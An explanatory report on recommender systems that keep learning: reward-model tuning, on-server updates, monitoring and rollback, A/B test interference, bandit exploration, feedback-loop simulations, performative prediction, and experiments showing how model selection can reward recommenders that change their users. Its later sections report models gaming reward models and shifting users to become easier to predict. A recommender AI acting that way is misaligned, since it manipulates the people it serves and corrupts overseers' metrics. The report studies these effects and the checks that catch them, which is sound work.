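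When a click predictor overrates a video, the system shows the video, people skip it, and the skips correct the model. A generator tuned against a reward model learns from that model's scores, so it also learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) explains that a ranking model trained on past recommendations is unreliable on unusual ones, so a generator can raise its score without recommending anything better. *MiniOneRec* (2025), a paper on an open-source recommender, reports that when a fixed model's scores were added to the reward, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

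TAGR has some protection against this. The similarity score ties the generator to what users did, and the ordinary training steps pull it back between bursts of reward tuning. These steps made a difference in a test on stored data. Without reward tuning, the stream that a user entered next was among the model's top 128 candidates 74.68% of the time. Continuous reward tuning left the figure at 74.69%, while tuning in bursts raised it to 77.23%. When the team tuned on candidates from an outdated copy of the generator, the figure fell to 69.82%.

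In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trace some of the instability to a ratio used in common tuning methods. These methods multiply each correction by the candidate's current probability divided by its probability when the system sampled it. If the probability has since risen from 1% to 5%, the correction for a bad score becomes five times as large. The usual cap limits this ratio for good scores but not for bad ones, so a few bad candidates can dominate training. TAGR samples from the current generator, and its formula has no such ratio.

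TAGR's reward model learns to predict the revenue estimates of Kuaishou's production ranking model, so the generator is optimized for a prediction of a prediction. The reward model also keeps learning, so a higher average reward this week may only mean that it now gives higher scores to the same recommendations. To compare two weeks, an operator would have to score both with the same saved copy of the reward model.

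Kuaishou has also tuned its video recommender on users' reactions without a reward model. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), this raised watch time by 0.610% in a live test, compared with 0.537% with a reward model. Combining the two raised it by only 0.118%. Learning from reactions became practical only after full release, because the method requires reactions to the model's own recommendations. These reactions are still implicit labels, so a model tuned on them can learn to get people to watch things they wouldn't endorse.

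Engineers have to decide how much each score counts, whatever supplies it. Yandex tested different weights for likes on Sona's teacher, with 5% of users in each group. Likes did not change significantly when the ranking formula had no separate term for them. They rose by 6.56% with the term, and by 11.93% when the team doubled its weight. The number of active users grew most with the term at its original weight.

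### LiveUpdate: training where the recommendations are served

Sona and TAGR train in one place and copy the result to another. With the largest models, the copying itself causes much of the delay, which is why Yu and colleagues propose training on the serving machines. LiveUpdate leaves the large embedding table W unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The embedding for ID number i becomes

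W[i] + A[i] × B.

If embeddings have 16 numbers, A[i] might have only three. B is a 3-by-16 matrix, shared by all the IDs in the table, that expands those three numbers into 16. This low-rank addition works if updates to different IDs mostly move their embeddings in the same few directions. In Criteo's advert data, three to six directions captured 80% of the variation, depending on the table. LiveUpdate also drops the additions for IDs that rarely change, which keeps the extra memory to about 2% of the size of the embedding tables.

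Each machine trains on the last ten minutes of its own traffic, so a purchase made an hour after the advert comes too late to be included. The machines' models also differ for a while, because each machine serves different users. The machines exchange their changes at intervals, and if two have changed the same ID, they keep the change from the machine with the higher number. Once an hour, they load a full update from the main training system to clear accumulated errors.

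Yu and colleagues say that LiveUpdate cuts the delay from more than 20 minutes to under a second. That figure can only describe the step from trained parameters to live ones, which no longer involves a transfer between clusters. In their tests, the machines updated every five or ten minutes. At the five-minute setting, training took three to five minutes of each hour, or 15 to 25 seconds per update. *Mutable Low-Rank Sketches for Retrain-Free Recommendation* (Garcia, 2026) describes LiveUpdate's freshness as "minute-scale", which fits the tests better.

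The tests ran on eight machines, with stored and synthetic data and no live users. With updates every ten minutes, LiveUpdate's AUC was 0.09% to 0.20% higher than that of a system copying all changed parameters. The paper estimates from other companies' figures that gains like these could raise revenue by up to 4.11%, but nobody has measured that increase.

### How to check a model that keeps changing

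An operator who can't review every update can still check the data going in, the updates themselves and their effects on users.

The checks on data can be simple. If the share of skips drops from 40% to 5% within a minute, the app's logging has probably broken, and training should stop until somebody has checked it. Sona's filters discard suspected fraud and bot activity and very short histories. They also discard responses to models under evaluation, which would otherwise feed back into the training data.

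An automatic gate tests each update and rejects it if it fails. *WeightRec* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes one for an experimental system in which a language model edits a recommender's parameters. The gate keeps an edit only if it improves accuracy on interactions that happened after those used to build it. For example, suppose only one person has watched a video, and an edit sets the video's embedding to match that person. The edit will score well on a test that includes that viewing, but it may not help predict the next viewer. The gate delays updates, because an update tested on the next ten minutes of data goes live at least ten minutes later.

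Operators can also release an update to a small share of users first. This catches crashes and sudden drops in use, but it is poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose a service has 400 million daily users and gives each new version to 1% of them for ten minutes. If each user visits once a day and visits are spread evenly over the day, about 28,000 people see the new version. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 would produce about three cases, too few to distinguish from chance.

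Measuring harms that develop slowly requires a long-term holdout, a group of users whom the operator keeps on a different system for months. If that system is a frozen model, it goes stale, and the comparison mixes the harm from online learning with the benefit of fresh parameters. A model that engineers retrain and review once a week would be a fairer comparison, provided it doesn't learn from what the online model showed to everyone else.

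When an alarm goes off, the operator can freeze the model by not copying new parameters to the servers. The feed still reacts to users, because their histories stay up to date. *X-split Argus* reports that its advert-ranking model lost little accuracy in tests after a day without new parameters, which is a good reason to freeze early and investigate afterwards. An operator can also automate part of the decision. Garcia describes a recommender that keeps its parameters fixed, measures how far the incoming data has moved from the data it was fitted to, and refits only when the gap grows large. The same measurement could be used to stop a model from learning when its incoming data suddenly changes.

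Rollback goes further and restores earlier parameters. LiveUpdate's structure would make part of this easy, because setting A to zero removes everything the serving machines have learned since the last hourly load. Yu and colleagues don't propose this, and it would not undo mistakes that came from the main training system. With any design, engineers must also remove the bad examples from the training queue, or the restored model will relearn the mistake.

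The published accounts say much more about speed and accuracy than about these checks.

| Check | Sona | TAGR | LiveUpdate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on training data | Fraud, bots, short histories, test models | None described | None described |
| Gate before each update | None described | None described | None described |
| Live comparison | 7 days, 15% of users in each group | Several weeks, 10% of traffic | None |
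| Long-term holdout | None described; test of several months planned | None described | None |
| Alarms | None described | None described | Response time only |
| Rollback | None described | None described | None described; hourly full update limits drift |

The Yandex and Kuaishou papers are about model design, so the companies may well have checks that the papers leave out. LiveUpdate has one alarm, which moves processors from training to serving when responses slow down. It does not check what the model recommends.

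### A thousand updates before the first verdict

At Sona's ten-minute interval, a model updates 1,008 times a week. Suppose a harm takes a week to measure, such as people cancelling their subscriptions or telling a survey that they regret the time they spent. The first measurement would then show the combined effect of about 1,000 updates that have already gone live.

If update 400 did the damage, about 600 later updates built on it. Engineers can't identify it from the weekly figure, so they would need saved versions to search through. Going back to update 399 would also throw away four days of learning. The restored model might then train on data from those four days, which records people's responses to the faulty model's recommendations.

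Release checks can run every ten minutes, but only on measures that change within ten minutes, such as clicks and skips. An update that raises clicks today and cancellations next month would pass every check. With daily releases, seven versions would go live before a result that takes a week to measure, and engineers could plausibly examine each one.

### A/B tests when both groups keep learning

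An A/B test randomly assigns users to two systems and compares the results. The comparison is valid only if what happens in one group doesn't affect the other, which isn't the case when recommenders train on pooled data. Brennan (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, calls the resulting error "symbiosis bias" and confirms it in a large test on a global recommender. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, recount a field experiment in which one group's recommender began to favour recently published content, and those users watched more of it. Users in the other group also started watching more of it, although their algorithm had not changed, because their model was learning from the first group's behaviour.

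Pooling data can even make the worse system win the test. Suppose listeners like an old song 50% of the time and a new song 60% of the time. System A always plays whichever song has done better so far, and after a few unlucky plays of the new song, it plays only the old one. System B follows the same rule but picks at random 10% of the time. On its own, A stays at 50%. B's random picks show that the new song is better, so B reaches 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 55% = 59.5%. If they share data, A learns from B's plays that the new song is better and reaches 60% without making any random picks. A then scores half a point higher in the test, although B would score 9.5 points higher if each ran alone.

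Li and colleagues prove more generally that a test can favor the worse system when that system is worse because it experiments too little, but not when it is worse because it experiments too much. They also suggest watching average results across the whole service while shifting more users to the apparent winner. If those results get worse, the test has probably picked the wrong system.

One remedy is to let each system learn only from its own users, but then both have less data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the pooled data and weighting each example by how likely it was to come from either group. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, instead discard examples on which the two systems would have made very different choices. In their simulation of advert auctions, splitting the data brought a model much closer to one trained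 without interference than pooling did. Keeping the 22% of the other system's examples on which both would have chosen the same advert brought it closer still. Their live test covered one advertiser for a few days. The cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 for the reference model, 9.73 for the model trained on pooled data, 10.74 for the one trained on split data and 20.02 for a version that filtered out examples by bid price. The ranges of uncertainty overlap so much that the live test adds little to the evidence from the simulation.

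The size of the test group also affects results. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, report that changes to the ranking formula at the game platform Roblox did better after full release than in earlier tests on some of the users. A system with few users has little influence on which items become popular or what creators make, so it is tested under conditions that the existing system has shaped. Zheng and Zhao recommend adding a stage in which each system serves half the users, and measuring again after release. They worry about missing improvements, but a small test could miss harms for the same reason, for instance if creators start making more extreme videos only once the whole platform rewards them.

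This affects how to read the results for Sona and TAGR. The Sona team notes that its model trained on logs from the existing production system, which might explain why it saw no decline in how much new music people heard. After full release, Sona would increasingly learn from reactions to its own narrower choice of tracks. Ye and colleagues do not say whether TAGR and the older system trained on each other's data during their test. The reported gains are good evidence of how the systems performed in the weeks tested, with those shares of users, but weaker evidence of how either would perform after a year of learning mostly from reactions to its own recommendations.

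## Yahoo's news recommender and the limits of learning from what was shown

A recommender that learns from reactions to its own recommendations gets no feedback on items it never shows. Engineers at Yahoo faced this problem in 2009 when choosing which story to feature on the company's front page, then one of the most visited pages on the internet. Editors kept a pool of about twenty articles and refreshed it every hour. A new article had no clicks yet, and one that happened to get few clicks from its first readers could look worse than it was.

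In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), Li, Chu and colleagues treated choosing which article to show as a "bandit" problem, named after the slot machine. A gambler learns what a machine pays only by playing it, and has to divide the money between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might turn out better. In a recommender, showing items partly to learn how users react to them is called exploration. The simplest method, ε-greedy, usually shows the article with the best click rate so far, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. It therefore keeps showing some articles even after there is good evidence that others get more clicks.

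### Two rounds of LinUCB

Li and colleagues proposed an algorithm called LinUCB, which explores where it is most uncertain. It gives each article a a score and shows the one with the highest:

score = xᵀθₐ + α √(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x).

Here x is a list of numbers that describes the reader, and θₐ is a list of weights fitted to the article's clicks so far, so the first term is the predicted click rate. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix Aₐ grows each time the article appears, mostly in the direction of the readers who saw it, so the bonus is large when few similar readers have seen the article. Engineers choose α, which scales the bonus. At Yahoo, x had six entries: the reader's similarity to each of five groups, and a constant 1.

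With only the constant, the formula reduces to

score = clicks / (1 + displays) + α / √(1 + displays).

Suppose α = 0.3 and readers have seen article A 99 times and clicked it 11 times. They have seen article B three times and never clicked it.

| Round | Score of A | Score of B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11/100 + 0.3/10 = 0.140 | 0/4 + 0.3/2 = 0.150 | LinUCB shows B; the reader ignores it |
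| 2 | 0.140 | 0/5 + 0.3/√5 = 0.134 | LinUCB shows A |

If the reader had clicked B in the first round, B's score would have risen to 0.334. Without the bonus, the algorithm would have shown A both times and might never have returned to B. But three displays without a click are weak evidence, since an article with a true click rate of 11% gets no clicks from its first three readers 70% of the time. With the bonus, if readers keep clicking A at the same rate, A's bonus shrinks until its score falls below B's after about 55 more displays, and LinUCB shows B again.

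### Replaying 36 million visits

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on logged visits rather than live readers. Yahoo had picked the featured article at random for part of its traffic. The researchers used one day of this randomized traffic to tune each algorithm and about 36 million visits from the following week to compare them.

The researchers replayed the visits in order and let the algorithm choose an article for each. If its choice matched the article Yahoo had shown, the algorithm learned from the reader's response, and the response counted towards its click rate. If not, they skipped the visit. Because Yahoo had chosen articles at random, the matching visits were a fair sample of what would have happened if the algorithm had made the choices. However, with twenty articles, this method discards 19 out of 20 visits on average.

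The proof that the method works assumes that visits are independent, which isn't true when people return to the same page. So in a companion paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) compared the method with live results. They took the articles that one of Yahoo's live systems had favoured over ten days and replayed those choices against 40 million random displays. Once they counted repeated views of the same article as one, the estimated click rate was very close to the live rate every day.

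In the replay, LinUCB drew 12.5% more clicks than an ε-greedy algorithm that used no information about the reader. Most of that gain came from personalisation, since ε-greedy with the same reader information as LinUCB gained 10.8%. LinUCB's exploration bonus mattered more when data was scarce: with only 1% of the data, the best version of LinUCB gained 20.1% and the matching version of ε-greedy gained 8.8%. A platform where users upload new videos every second is closer to the scarce-data case.

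### What another policy would have earned

Few companies would show random items to a large share of their users. A log is still useful if the system was more likely to show some items than others, as long as it recorded the probability of each display. Engineers can then estimate how well a different policy, or rule for choosing items, would have performed.

Suppose 1,000 people visit a site, half of them sports fans. The current policy shows a sports article to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others. Of the 450 fans who see it, 90 click. Of the 50 others, 2 click. The article's click rate in the log is 92/500, or 18.4%, but that mostly reflects who saw it. To estimate what would happen if everyone saw it, engineers divide each click by the probability of the display that led to it:

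(90/0.9 + 2/0.1) / 1,000 = (100 + 20) / 1,000 = 12%.

This is the right answer, because fans click the article 20% of the time and other readers 4%. The method is called inverse propensity scoring. If the new policy also chooses at random, engineers multiply each click by the new policy's probability of showing that article to that reader and divide by the old policy's probability of doing so.

The method works badly when the probabilities are tiny. If the old policy had a one-in-a-million chance of showing a video, one click on it is weighted as a million clicks. In a log of 10,000 displays, that click alone would put the estimated rate at 100 clicks per display. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) gives a similar example and concludes that the method has had little impact on production systems, but *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems* (2022)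 calls it the de facto choice, especially in industry. Engineers can cap the weights, but the cap then affects which policy looks best.

Choosing uniformly at random can still produce very inaccurate estimates of how a new policy would perform, as *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows in an example with 10,000 options. It proposes instead choosing at random among the ten options that look best for each user. This concentrates the data where a sensible new policy would need it, but leaves the other 9,990 options untested for that user. As *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) points out, the usual estimates are severely biased when there is no randomness at all. They rely on reweighting the logged data, which can't account for options that had no chance of being shown.

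Recording the probabilities at the moment of display matters more with online learning. An engineer who forgot to record them could recompute them from a model that is updated weekly, but usually not from one that changes every minute. Monolith's servers already save the features behind each recommendation, so saving the probability too would add little overhead.

### Simulated users

An afternoon of simulation can cover years of the feedback loop running with little or no exploration, but the results depend on how the simulated people behave.

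*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items appeared and each user picked one, based on their own taste and the item's rank. The study compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that was given every user's true tastes. It measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user. If two people each pick ten items and share four, they have picked 16 different items between them, so the overlap is 4 out of 16, or 25%.

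With a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the effect then faded. When the researchers retrained at every step, all the recommenders except the random one made users more alike than their tastes justified. This effect kept growing without making the recommendations more useful, and the users with the least useful recommendations tended to be those whose choices had converged most. In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data with a method similar to inverse propensity scoring reduced the convergence and made the recommendations more useful.

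A model trained once could recommend only items that existed at the time, so its influence may have faded simply because its list grew old. This makes it harder to compare one round of training with many. Since tastes never changed in the simulation, it shows that recommenders can change what people choose, but not that they change what people want.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) makes the opposite assumption. It simulates one user, who has a level of interest in each of 100 items, and a system that shows five items at a time. For a typical item that the user can come to like, a click raises interest a little and a display without a click lowers it. The size of the change differs between items, and for some the direction is reversed. Under every algorithm except random choice, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests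 soon narrowed to five items. The user's interests drifted fastest under an algorithm that always picked the items whose appeal was growing fastest, followed by one that knew the user's current interests perfectly, then two bandit algorithms, and finally random choice.

Exploring with a little random noise made the all-knowing algorithm narrow the user's interests faster, because it found items more habit-forming than those it already ranked highest. More noise slowed the narrowing. A steady supply of new items helped most when the algorithm tried them. With enough new items, the bandit algorithms stopped driving interests to extremes, but the algorithms that knew the user's interests or how they would grow still did.

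Jiang and colleagues model a user who never gets bored. They prove that when interest reinforces itself in this way, the user's interest in any item shown often enough becomes extreme. The simulation can therefore be used to compare how fast algorithms narrow a user's interests, but not to determine whether real people's interests narrow at all. They also acknowledge that interest can't be observed directly, and that they left out any influence of users or items on each other.

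More recent simulations start from real records. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of Last.fm, a music site. It simulated two years with monthly batch retraining and varied how often people followed the recommendations. On the Amazon data, purchases became more concentrated on a few products as people followed recommendations more often. With one recommender, a standard measure of inequality in sales between products (0 for equal, 1 for most unequal) rose from 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did.

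Their results for individuals depend on whether users are compared with each other or over time. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier paper, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, that the loop makes each person's purchases more varied. In the 2026 study, simulated users who followed more recommendations often ended up with more varied choices than those who followed fewer, but everyone's choices became less varied over the two years. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this decline to the loop, yet it also happened among users who ignored the recommender. Those users chose largely from popular items and their own past favourites, which would narrow anyone's habits over time.

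### A bedtime reminder

A field experiment gives better evidence that a small change in what a system shows can have lasting effects. In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a week, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

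*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, and because it rarely showed them such videos, it got little evidence of the error. The campaign forced it to explore, people responded, and the recommender kept recommending related videos.

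Random assignment is strong evidence that the campaign raised use, but weaker evidence for the explanation, because the platform didn't run a version of the recommender that ignored the new responses. A history update could also have changed these users' feeds. The effect is also surprisingly large. Only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others, so an average rise of 14.75% across the treated group would mean a far larger rise among the people who saw one extra video.

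### When repeated retraining settles

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of models whose predictions change what they predict. They write D(θ) for the data the world produces while a model with parameters θ is in use, and study what happens when engineers keep retraining the model on the data it has just influenced.

The answer depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the data responds to the model:

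W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖.

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between two sets of parameters, and W₁ is the "earth mover's distance" between the two sets of data they produce. This is the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one set into the other. β is a limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters vary, so a large γ means that the loss rises quickly as the parameters move away from their best value.

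Perdomo and colleagues prove that if

ε < γ/β,

repeated retraining approaches a single stable point, where retraining changes nothing. Each round cuts the remaining distance to at most εβ/γ of what it was. If ε is equal to γ/β or larger, retraining can fail to settle.

Suppose θ is a model's prediction of how many hours of cooking videos people will watch each week. The system bases its recommendations on θ, and people then watch z = 1 + 0.5θ hours. The loss is ½(z − θ)². Its slope is θ − z, which changes by one unit for each unit of θ or z, so β and γ are both 1 and the threshold is 1. The sensitivity is 0.5. Each retraining sets θ to the hours people watched under the previous model. The right-hand column shows the same process with a stronger response.

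| Retraining | θ if people watch 1 + 0.5θ | θ if people watch 1 + 1.2θ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.37 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 |

With 0.5, the distance to 2 halves each time and θ approaches 2. With 1.2, every increase in θ produces a larger increase in viewing, so θ grows without bound. Real people have limited hours in the week, so the growth would eventually stop, but at a point set by those limits rather than by what they enjoy.

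Even when the model settles, the result isn't necessarily good for users. At θ = 2, the model predicts two hours and people watch two hours, so an accuracy test would show no error, even though people would have watched only one hour with no recommendations (θ = 0). Perdomo and colleagues also show that the stable model may not be the most accurate one. In their example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, the model with the lowest error makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. This raises the separate question of whether a recommender could gain by changing its users.

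Data that the model doesn't influence weakens the loop. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share s of the data is independent of the model, the condition relaxes to ε < γ/((1 − s)β). Suppose a quarter of the training data in the right-hand column came from people who never saw the recommendations and watch one hour. Retraining would then give 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (1 + 1.2θ) = 1 + 0.9θ, which settles, but only at 10 hours.

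Engineers can't easily check whether their own system meets the condition. The theorem requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, which a large neural network's loss doesn't do. This is one reason *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the theory in terms of a model's predictions instead of its parameters. Measuring ε would require deploying different models and watching how people respond. The value of ε also depends on the system's reach. For a traffic app, *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) suggests that ε is roughly proportional to the number of users, because a forecast affects traffic only if people read it.

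### The same loop at different speeds

A recommender can have a feedback loop without online learning, since every step in that table is a batch retraining. Barlacchi and colleagues' simulated model retrained once a month and still concentrated purchases on a few products. Online learning changes how fast the loop can run and how many chances engineers have to interrupt it.

An online learner takes many small steps towards the latest data. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first case moves from 0 to 0.1, 0.195 and 0.285, heading towards the same end point of 2. It covers half the distance in 14 steps, or about a quarter of an hour at one step a minute, while a model retrained weekly needs a week. The second case also diverges under online learning, but in smaller steps.

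This arithmetic assumes that people respond at once. Clicks can change within a minute of a new recommendation, but tastes and habits probably take weeks to change. For those slower changes, a model that updates every minute may not drift much faster than one that updates every night. The difference should be greatest where behaviour changes quickly, as when showing a clip raises its views, which leads the system to show it more.

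Weekly retraining gives engineers a chance to stop when they see θ go from 1 to 2.2 to 3.64, but only if they are looking for it. They usually check whether the new model predicts recent behaviour better than the old one, and in both columns of the table it does. To notice the drift, they need a long-term holdout that the loop hasn't affected, such as a group that sees randomly chosen items.

### Who sees the experiments

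Exploration lets a system learn about items it would otherwise ignore and can slow the narrowing of its recommendations, but it also means showing people items the system predicts they will like less. Yahoo's log gives an idea of how many clicks this loses. With ε-greedy, visits that included exploration drew 17% fewer clicks than visits on which the site only used what it had learned. When an algorithm chose what to explore based on uncertainty, the loss was under 2%. Readers who got a purely random article clicked 37% less often than those who got ε-greedy's best choice.

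How an operator distributes random recommendations among users matters as much as how many it shows in total. On the platform in the bedtime experiment, a typical feed runs to about 400 videos a day. If the operator chooses 1% of videos at random, everyone gets about four random videos a day. If it gives 1% of users an entirely random feed, the total is the same, but those users get a service that hardly works. Yahoo used both approaches in 2009. In May it drew the random group afresh at each page view, and later that year it used browser cookies, which kept the same readers in the group. Keeping the same readers is harder on them, but it is the only way to measure the effects of months without personalisation.

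There are less disruptive ways for a recommender to gather new information. *Bridging Passive and Active* (2026) describes a system that suggests questions for users to ask a chatbot. When its engineers added questions that users had typed themselves, the number of different suggestions people saw rose by 30.65%, and the number of days they were active rose by 0.04%. *DEGR* (2026) reports a seven-day test at the Chinese online shop JD, where a new system for reordering recommendations raised the click rate by 1.22%, but by only 0.72% without a rule that favoured more exploratory and varied lists. So exploration doesn't always reduce clicks, even in the short run.

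An average can still conceal harm to some users. A random cooking video wastes a few seconds for most viewers, while a random video about dieting could do real harm to someone with an eating disorder. Yahoo's editors had approved every article in the pool, so the worst outcome of a random choice was a dull story. A platform that explores among unreviewed uploads has no such limit on harm. It can restrict its experiments to videos that pass a safety filter, but then it learns nothing about the videos the filter wrongly removed.

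## Experiments on whether a recommender gains by changing its users

A recommender's accuracy can rise because it predicts its users better, or because its users become easier to predict. Suppose a news site's model predicts clicks correctly 90% of the time for 500 readers and 60% of the time for another 500, so its overall accuracy is 75%. If its recommendations drive away half of the second group, accuracy rises to (450 + 150) / 750 = 80%, even though the model hasn't become better at predicting any reader's clicks.

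Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call this auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that a model's outputs change the data it later receives. The shift can affect who uses a service, as in the example, or what the same people click. It isn't always harmful. A good collision alarm changes its own data because drivers who hear it brake and avoid crashes. The theory of performative prediction in the previous section describes where such a feedback loop settles. Krueger and colleagues ask whether training favours models that change the data in ways that improve their own performance.

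Three claims are easy to confuse here. The first is that recommendations change people, as the bedtime videos changed how late viewers stayed on the app. The second is that training rewards the change, so that it favors models that cause the change over models that don't. The third is that the system plans the change, by predicting how a recommendation will affect a user later and choosing it for that reason. The second can be true without the third, just as flowers evolved to attract bees without any plant knowing about bees.

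### A game against one's past self

Krueger and colleagues built a game simple enough to show exactly what an algorithm has learned. At each step the algorithm either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its current and previous actions.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. In a recommender, this would be like making a recommendation that loses a click today but changes the user so that later recommendations do better. The researchers wanted a learner that ignores such delayed gains, so a learner passes the test by defecting, despite the name. Always defecting earns −0.5 a step, and always cooperating earns 0.

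They trained the learner only on its immediate reward. Defecting gives 0.5 more reward now, whatever the learner did last time, so training makes defecting more likely. The extra 1 for cooperating arrives a step later, and training credits it to whatever the learner does then. Learners trained this way almost always passed. In the paper's terms, the incentive to cooperate is present but hidden. Ordinary click prediction hides incentives in the same way, because each update compares the prediction for one recommendation with that recommendation's label and gives no credit for what the user does next month.

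The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains a group of learners side by side. After each interval of a set number of steps, it replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's score was its reward on the last step of the interval. If two learners in a group of ten happen to cooperate throughout, they score 0 and the other eight score −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperators. Each learner still trained on the same immediate reward, but large groups often ended up cooperating.

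Among groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, larger groups failed more often because they are more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying. Shorter intervals also caused more failures because they give the outer loop more chances to copy such a learner.

A prediction task gave the same result. The learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one number adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error at that step, but it removes all of the other number's variance at the next step. Ordinary training settled on guesses near zero, but population-based training often did not.

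Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the game after each step. A learner that cooperates still loses 0.5, but the learner that takes its place gets the 1. In both tests, this cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a group of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

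Training on immediate reward doesn't always hide the incentive, even without an outer loop. The researchers also tested Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, set to ignore future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, it still mostly cooperated. A learner that tends to repeat its actions usually cooperates just after cooperating, when rewards are higher, so it overestimates the value of cooperating. But the learner always defected unless the researchers gave it an artificial first memory and starting position.

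### A simulated news site

The second experiment was closer to a real recommender. It had ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user arrived, a small neural network chose an article type for the top position, and the user clicked on an article according to their interests. The more that type of user liked the top article, the more often they came back, and if they disliked it, they came back less often. Their interest in that type of article also rose slightly, whether or not they had clicked on it. Krueger and colleagues based this rule on the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before.

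One experiment used 20 copies of a recommendation site, each with its own network learning to predict clicks. It was run 20 times with and without an outer loop that replaced the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests drifted faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

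Greater accuracy might by itself lead a recommender to change its users more, so the researchers also compared networks with equal accuracy. The networks from the outer loop were associated with larger changes in users above 60% accuracy and smaller changes below it. This suggests that selection favours changing users only once the networks are accurate enough to benefit from it.

Context swapping didn't help here. The 20 sites started with the same users, but these diverged over time, so a network moved to another site was applied to users it had not been trained on. Swapping made ordinary training worse and had little effect on how much users changed under the outer loop.

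The experiment shows that the way engineers select models can make recommendations change simulated users more, without any change to what the models are trained to predict. The result held when the mix of users started out roughly even and changed faster than their interests did. The experiment can't show whether recommendations change real people, because the researchers wrote that effect into the simulation.

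### Update schedules and the choice of winners

These experiments suggest that updating a recommender more often does not in itself make it more likely to exploit its users. Even if a model trains every minute on immediate clicks, that training does not reward it for changing what people click next month. Comparing versions of the model and keeping the one that scores best can reward such changes.

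Suppose two versions of a video feed predict equally well, and on the first day of a test people watch ten minutes of each. Version A leaves their tastes alone, while version B gradually gives them a taste for videos that are easy to supply. After four weeks, people watch 10.0 minutes a day with A and 10.3 with B, so the company releases B. In this example, the length of the test and the number of versions tried both matter more than the synchronisation interval. A one-day test would have shown no difference, and trying more versions makes it more likely that one of them is like B.

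In most A/B tests each user stays in one group, so if a version of the recommender changes its users, any resulting gain appears in that version's own results. An operator could imitate context swapping by reassigning users to groups every day. Changes that version B made to users would then improve version A's results about as much as B's. The operator would then need a separate long-term holdout to check for lasting harm.

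Population-based training copies a winner's parameters, along with any behavior the winner learned by chance. A company also preserves such behavior if it lets the winning model keep learning after the test. If it instead retrains the winning design from scratch, only behavior that the design reliably produces will return.

### Thirty recommendations about politics

Some recommenders are trained to increase later rewards as well as immediate ones. Reinforcement learning can train a model on the total reward that follows an action, with later rewards counting for less. If a reward is multiplied by 0.9 for each step into the future, a click ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of a click now. With a multiplier of 0, only the next click counts, as in Krueger and colleagues' game. With a higher multiplier, the incentive to change users is explicit, because the clicks that follow from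 changing them count toward the total.

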